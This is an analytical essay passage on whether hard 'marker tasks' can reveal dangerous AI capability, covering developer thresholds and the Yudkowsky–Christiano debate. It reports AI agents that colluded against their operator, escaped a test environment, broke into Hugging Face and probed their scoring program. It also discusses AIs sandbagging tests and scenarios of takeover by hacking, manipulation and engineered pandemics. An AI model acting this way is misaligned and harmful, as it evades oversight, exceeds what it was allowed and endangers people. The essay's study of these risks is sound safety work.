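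About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55.3% without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

So few participants finished that the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit, but its results make a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Participants also had to do the work by hand, so the trial can't show what an AI could achieve by directing skilled technicians or an automated laboratory.

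### The thresholds developers use

AI companies restrict their models without waiting for them to build a nanomachine. They set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities based on the harm each ability would make possible, not on whether all of humanity could match the AI.

In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, the highest level of cybersecurity capability is called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

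Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it can help groups with more expertise make novel weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes.

| Threshold | What the AI would make possible | Status |
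|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Attacks on well-defended systems with little or no human help | GPT-6 Astra reached it, by OpenAI's assessment of 1 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Known weapons in the hands of people with basic training | Anthropic has used safeguards against this since 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed an earlier version of the threshold |
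| Anthropic's CB-2 | Novel weapons with far worse effects | Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, by Anthropic's assessment of June 2026 |

The decision about Mythos 5 was not entirely reassuring, because Anthropic acknowledges in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". OpenAI gave only a small group of testers full access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

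A model could cross CB-1 by explaining something many experts already know how to do. The task wouldn't be difficult for humanity as a whole, but the explanation might still help someone kill a great many people. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, is extremely difficult but crosses none of these thresholds.

CB-1 and CB-2 are mostly about people misusing an AI, so neither measures dangerous competence as such. An AI that helped a terrorist might have no ability to resist its own operators. OpenAI's Critical level comes closer to measuring this competence, because an AI that could break into well-defended systems would have one of the main skills it needs to escape human control. The AI would also need somewhere to run and a way to avoid being found and shut down.

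Developers can test for these abilities in much less time than a six-month nanotechnology project would take. But they set the thresholds and judge their own models, and they lose money when a restriction delays a product. They are therefore more credible when they decide that a model has crossed a threshold than when they decide that it hasn't.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later.

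OpenAI said it had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. The agents communicated through unauthorized channels, gained access to the internet and entered other companies' systems. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of the damage.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, large-scale cooperation among AI agents against their operator's wishes had been mostly a theoretical concern.

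The agents seem to have been trying to do well on the test. Early reporting by Fortune (2026) described them as looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how their scoring program worked. On either account, they resemble Gillen and Barnett's hypothetical AI, which learns to solve puzzles and attacks the program that checks its answers. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

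The incident bears on the argument's fifth premise, about an AI's aims, because it shows that an AI can do serious harm without wanting power or wishing anyone ill. The agents were pursuing something close to the goal OpenAI had given them, by means OpenAI had not allowed. An AI with a larger goal might treat people the way these agents treated Hugging Face, as something to get through on the way to its goal. One incident can't show how often that would happen, and the reduced safeguards probably made this one more likely.

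The evidence on ability is more mixed. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their tests. Better monitoring might have stopped the agents much sooner, so the incident may reflect OpenAI's supervision as much as its models' ability.

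Still, one company's defenders contained the attack, and another company then shut down the agents. The agents had escaped from a test for a few days, which is far short of permanently escaping human control or overpowering humanity. The model behind the attack is also not known to have completed any marker task. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, about two months after the break-in.

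## Where the line between useful and dangerous AI is hard to draw

The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell well short of dangerous competence, but the break-in suggests how an AI might reach it without being able to build nanomachines. If a marker task is used as a test, some dangerous AIs may fail it and some harmless ones may pass.

### A worked example

Suppose people give the same marker task to 100 AI systems, 20 of which are dangerous. Five of the dangerous systems complete the task, and so does one of the 80 harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

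| | Complete the task | Fail | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Harmless | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Share that are dangerous | 5 of 6, about 83% | 15 of 94, about 16% | 20% |

Before the test, any one system had a 20% chance of being dangerous. Success raises that chance to about 83%, because a dangerous system is 20 times as likely to succeed as a harmless one. Failure only lowers it to 16%, because most systems of both kinds fail. Failure would lower it to 5% only if about 16 of the 20 dangerous systems could complete the task.

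How strongly a success indicates danger depends heavily on how many harmless systems pass. If five had passed instead of one, a success would mean only a 50% chance of danger. The premises linking difficulty to danger are reasons to expect very few harmless AIs to pass. The result also depends on the share of systems that are dangerous to begin with. If only 20 systems in 1,000 were dangerous and both kinds succeeded at their original rates, a success would mean about a 29% chance of danger.

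Nobody can measure the real rates for nanotechnology or cryonics revival, since no AI has done either.

A dangerous AI might also fail the test on purpose. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warns that an AI that understands its situation can deceive people about how smart it is. If three of the five dangerous systems that could do the task pretended they couldn't, a system that failed would still have a 19% chance of being dangerous, almost the same as before the test.

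Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky relies too much on scenarios in which AIs lie in wait like this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that if developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, the training will weed out those that hold back. That seems right for tasks an AI practises in training, but the argument is weaker for a marker task, which the AI would probably attempt only once and could easily recognise as unusual.

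### Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists

The line would be easy to draw if a passively safe AI could perform a pivotal act, because developers could build an AI just strong enough for that act and stop there. Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin* that nobody has named a pivotal act that a passively safe AI could perform because none exists.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't prevent an AI catastrophe by themselves today, partly because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that changed this would have to find a plan that people couldn't have found. He thinks people also couldn't work out everything the plan would do, because an AI whose plans they fully understand is weaker than they are in that subject. They would have to trust the AI, and its weakness would no longer protect them. He adds that a sponge is very passively safe, but building one doesn't stop another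 company from destroying the world six months later.

Let x be the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous, and y the level at which it can perform a pivotal act. A weak pivotal act requires:

y < x

Yudkowsky believes AI becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability than it needs to perform a pivotal act. If he is right, every AI that performs one is dangerous, but so is every AI between the two levels, which would fail the test. His claim therefore gives equally good reason both to take success seriously and to avoid relying on failure as a sign of safety.

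The lack of a published example is only moderate evidence that x comes first. One writer who responded to the list said he wouldn't publish an idea he thought would work, and Yudkowsky has also kept his own preferred act to himself.

Ability may also not fit on a single scale. *The Problem* predicts that weak AIs will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", so different AIs might reach x and y in different orders.

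### Christiano's reply

Christiano agrees that powerful AIs may well disempower humanity permanently, and that this could happen abruptly, but he calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the risk without any single contribution having to be decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls "free energy", roughly the unclaimed resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

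Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how AIs will learn. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train an AI by letting it fail to build nanotechnology a million times, so it would have to apply what it learned on cheaper, safer tasks to a very different one. Christiano thinks early AIs will train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine the abilities they gain in large projects that at first involve many people. If so, a project could complete a marker task even if none of its AIs could do so alone.

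Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether people can check an AI's work. Christiano says that in almost every area of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky compares people to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design for an air conditioner and still can't tell why the air comes out cold. Christiano's point is convincing about whether a machine does its job, because people can switch it on and see. But switching it on may be a bad way to find out whether it also does something harmful.

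Christiano mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. The systems of 2026 fit his expectation that AIs will do many less impressive things before they build nanotechnology, but they don't show that those achievements will make the world safe in time. In an exchange in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky asks how anyone plans to use weak AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

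### How weaker AIs change the comparison

Christiano expects that by the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed them "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. Those research advances would make the marker task easier.

The definition of a marker task has to specify which tools "all of humanity" has in the comparison. Suppose nanotechnology would take today's researchers 30 years. An AI that built it in six months would be 60 times as fast. But if weaker AIs had already made all research ten times as fast, everyone else would need only three years, and the new AI would be six times as fast.

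Better tools might also help people defend themselves, which would raise the level of capability at which an AI becomes dangerous. In the discussion after Yudkowsky's list, one commenter hoped to keep the world in a state where no single AI could kill everyone. Another replied that people would need defences against nanotechnology, plagues, attacks on power grids and many other threats before any hostile AI could use them. Some defences might be harder to build than the attacks. Defenders would also have to obey laws and might not trust their own AIs. For example, protecting nuclear weapons from hacking might require giving an AI access to the weapons' computer systems, which the military would probably refuse.

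*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts no clear gap between the development of AI that can do expert-level AI research by itself and the deployment of powerful agents at scale. If that is right, testers won't have a period in which to examine one very capable AI while everyone else is still using weak ones.

### An AI that is superhuman only at nanotechnology

Some people hope for an AI that is too weak to overpower humanity but strong enough to do something very useful. One version would be superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than people at hacking or manipulation. This is the same idea as MIRI's medicine-only AI, except that nanotechnology is much more dangerous than medicine.

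Yudkowsky would build a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use for it, and that tries to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks this gives people a better chance than using several AIs to watch one another, though still not a good one. AIs watching one another would have to think about minds and deception, the subjects he most wants to avoid. An alarm would go off if the single AI started thinking about minds, human or artificial, and the operators would then have to end the project. If they just interrupted that line of thought and carried on, he says, the twentieth such thought would escape detection.

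Drexler prefers AIs with focused abilities in engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences. People would use them to build physical defences before hostile AIs became strong. He compares this to bolting a table to the floor instead of flipping it. His plan needs no single decisive act, but the defenders must move early and have far more resources than their opponents.

One commenter asked how Yudkowsky knew that the technology needed for a pivotal act could be designed without thinking about minds. Another doubted that careful researchers could build Drexler's collection of focused AIs before someone less careful built a general one, unless the careful researchers had at least 100 times the resources.

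In a separate exchange, two commenters debated whether an AI could be skilled only at nanotechnology. One expected any AI able to design working nanotechnology to be far better than people at hacking and able to plan around its operators. The other replied that this assumed the AI would learn all those skills at once. The first agreed that a narrower AI might be possible, but thought its developers would have to watch its internal workings and steer what it learned, because confinement alone wouldn't be nearly safe enough for an AI they didn't understand.

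If developers succeeded, their AI would pass the test and still be harmless, at least by the definition of dangerous competence. But giving its product to anyone who asked would be unsafe.

### An AI that does alignment research

The other proposal for the middle range is an AI that can do alignment research better than people but can't perform a pivotal act. A commenter under the 2021 dialogue argued that such a range must exist. Yudkowsky thinks alignment research is worth people's time but attempting a pivotal act directly is not, which suggests that the research takes less ability. The commenter added that the range might be so narrow that AIs would cross it very quickly.

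Let a be the level at which an AI does alignment research better than people. The commenter's argument supports a < y, but safety requires a < x. If AIs become dangerous before they are good at alignment research, the range exists but doesn't provide a passively safe helper.

Another commenter, writing after the 2022 list, proposed asking a confined AI for an alignment textbook as good as one that ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could write in 20 years. Experts would check the proofs. They could also ask for more textbooks, resetting the AI each time so that it had no memory of the earlier ones, and compare the results. The commenter expected AIs to beat people at mathematics long before they beat people at deception, because evolution prepared us for deception but not mathematics.

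The replies questioned whether alignment research is much like mathematics. One commenter said that most of the work would be puzzling over how agents build other agents, so the AI would have to understand agents and deception. Another pointed out that a safe AI design must also withstand attack, and doubted that an AI could be superhuman at security without being superhuman at deception. The original commenter answered that some human security researchers are excellent at security and poor at deceiving people. That is a fair counterexample for humans, but it may not hold for much more capable AIs.

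In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen says he once told an audience that language models with a little extra training could become superhuman helpers and remain safe. He now thinks an AI can't do research without the outcome-directed search that he and Barnett describe.

A commenter thought a highly capable AI only needed to be able to pursue goals well and could pick different ones in different situations, which is less obviously dangerous than always pursuing one goal. Gillen answered that this arrangement is unstable. For example, someone who drops everything whenever they see ice cream gets less done, notices this and tries to stop. A capable researcher would similarly have a reason to get rid of goals that interfered with its long-term ones. Gillen said he didn't know how strong that pressure would be.

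Another commenter thought AIs could do a great deal of human-level safety research without being superhuman, citing an estimate that the developer of a future model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Gillen doubted that the work would be good enough. He said he might reconsider if models stayed exactly at the level of human researchers for more than two years, which would leave time to learn how to get good work out of them. *The Problem* describes a long pause near the level of the best human scientists as much less likely, partly because developers can increase an AI's computing power just by connecting more chips.

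Even a willing AI might produce research that nobody could evaluate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suggests that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than other science. He notes that similar problems would slow down research on making AI more capable, which would give companies strong reasons to solve them. But the solutions might come only after developers had lost much of the time they needed. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the related point that how much time AIs have still matters even if they do nearly all the alignment work.

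A middle range could also come from limiting the kind of AI people build rather than its overall ability. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* suggests that people could plausibly get many of the benefits of superintelligence without building agents that make long-term plans and are vastly superhuman at nearly everything. People still disagree about how much alignment research could be done without such agents.

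### Four borderline cases

A research team might build nanotechnology using many narrow tools. In a comment about the 2021 conversations, someone imagined software that could accurately predict how almost any arrangement of atoms behaves. People would drag atoms into place on a screen, let the software improve each part, and then build the first nanoscale arm in a laboratory. A critic replied that designs already exist and the hard part is assembling them.

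If this worked anyway, it would show that the task needs less flexible search than Gillen and Barnett would expect, at least when people provide the general intelligence. It would give little reason to think that any of the tools was dangerous, although the team would have a very powerful technology. Soares doesn't expect anyone to find a way to build world-saving nanotechnology by such unreflective methods, but he says that if someone does, it should immediately become the top priority.

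Success would be strong evidence of dangerous competence if one AI designed everything and people only followed its instructions, because the AI would have done nearly all the difficult thinking. It wouldn't have shown that it could find builders against its operators' wishes, but paying someone to mix ingredients is much easier than designing the machine. The builders might also be unable to tell a nanomachine from a booby trap that looked like one. The evidence would be weaker if the people had repeatedly worked out for themselves why a part had failed, because they would then have done part of the intellectual work.

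An AI that takes five years instead of six months has to do much less. In the earlier invented project, with 20 years of thinking and labour and 10 of experiments, the six-month deadline called for speed-ups of 100 and about 33. Speed-ups of 8 and 4 are enough to finish in five years:

20/8 + 10/4 = 5

That would still be extraordinary, but people would have much more time to supervise and contribute. Developers would also replace the AI several times during the project. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times in five years. The result would be evidence about the final model and everyone who had helped, but only weak evidence about the AI that began the project.

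The last case is an AI that succeeds through a shallow method and an enormous amount of computing power. Yudkowsky allowed that such a system might prove the ABC conjecture, but building nanotechnology this way would require a very accurate simulator, because repeated failures in physical experiments would be impractical. Success would show that the AI had a good simulator and searched for a long time, but not that it understood people, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

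The method could still transfer to breaking into computers, since an attacker can copy a program and try millions of attacks on the copy. Testers could learn more by repeating the design work with a hundredth of the computing power. If the AI then found nothing useful, it probably relied on brute-force search and would struggle to run on a few stolen machines. If it did nearly as well, the testers should be much more worried.

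### Taking over without nanotechnology

Several of Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous AI in *AGI Ruin* don't involve nanotechnology. One AI breaks into enough machines to build something smarter than itself. Another understands people well enough to manipulate them through any communication channel it has.

In a later discussion, one commenter thought that within days or weeks a superintelligence could earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers, and get people to do its physical work by hiring, threatening or tricking them. In this scenario, it could have them release new pandemics and later rebuild industry from salvaged chips, solar panels and robots.

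The other commenter replied that chips and robots depend on human industry, and that the electricity grid would fail within days if people stopped running it, so an AI that killed everyone too early might not survive. It would first have to automate much of the economy, or develop technology that could replace long supply chains, which the commenter expected to take at least a year of experiments. The first commenter pointed out that solar panels last for decades, so a few surviving machines would have plenty of time.

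Both commenters accepted that an AI could eventually take over without nanotechnology. The slower route would give people more chances to notice and stop the AI, so it matters a lot who is right about the timing. But the answer is less important to someone using nanotechnology as a marker, because on either route the AI could become dangerous without ever passing that test.

### A warning that comes too late

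If only dangerous AIs could complete a marker task, success would prove that an AI was dangerous, but by then it would have been working for up to six months with laboratories, materials and money. Yudkowsky lists situations in which alignment has to work on the first try, and the first is an AI that is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has people's permission to build one. Running the test with a capable enough AI would create that situation.

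The result would also be out of date. If time horizons double every four months, newer models would have horizons nearly three times as long by the end of a six-month test.

Easier tasks would give earlier warnings, but more harmless AIs would pass them too. Christiano expects such tasks to exist because AIs that can develop nanotechnology will come after AIs that did something slightly less impressive. If the same 100 systems were given an easier task, and 15 of the 20 dangerous ones and 20 of the 80 harmless ones completed it, a system that passed would have only a 43% chance of being dangerous. Failing would lower that chance to about 8%.

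The easier task is better for deciding which AIs need more safeguards, since people can add safeguards before they are sure an AI is dangerous. It may not persuade anyone who wants to keep going, because more than half of the systems that passed would be harmless. Christiano doesn't expect a strong consensus that AI is catastrophically risky until it already poses a meaningful existential risk each year.
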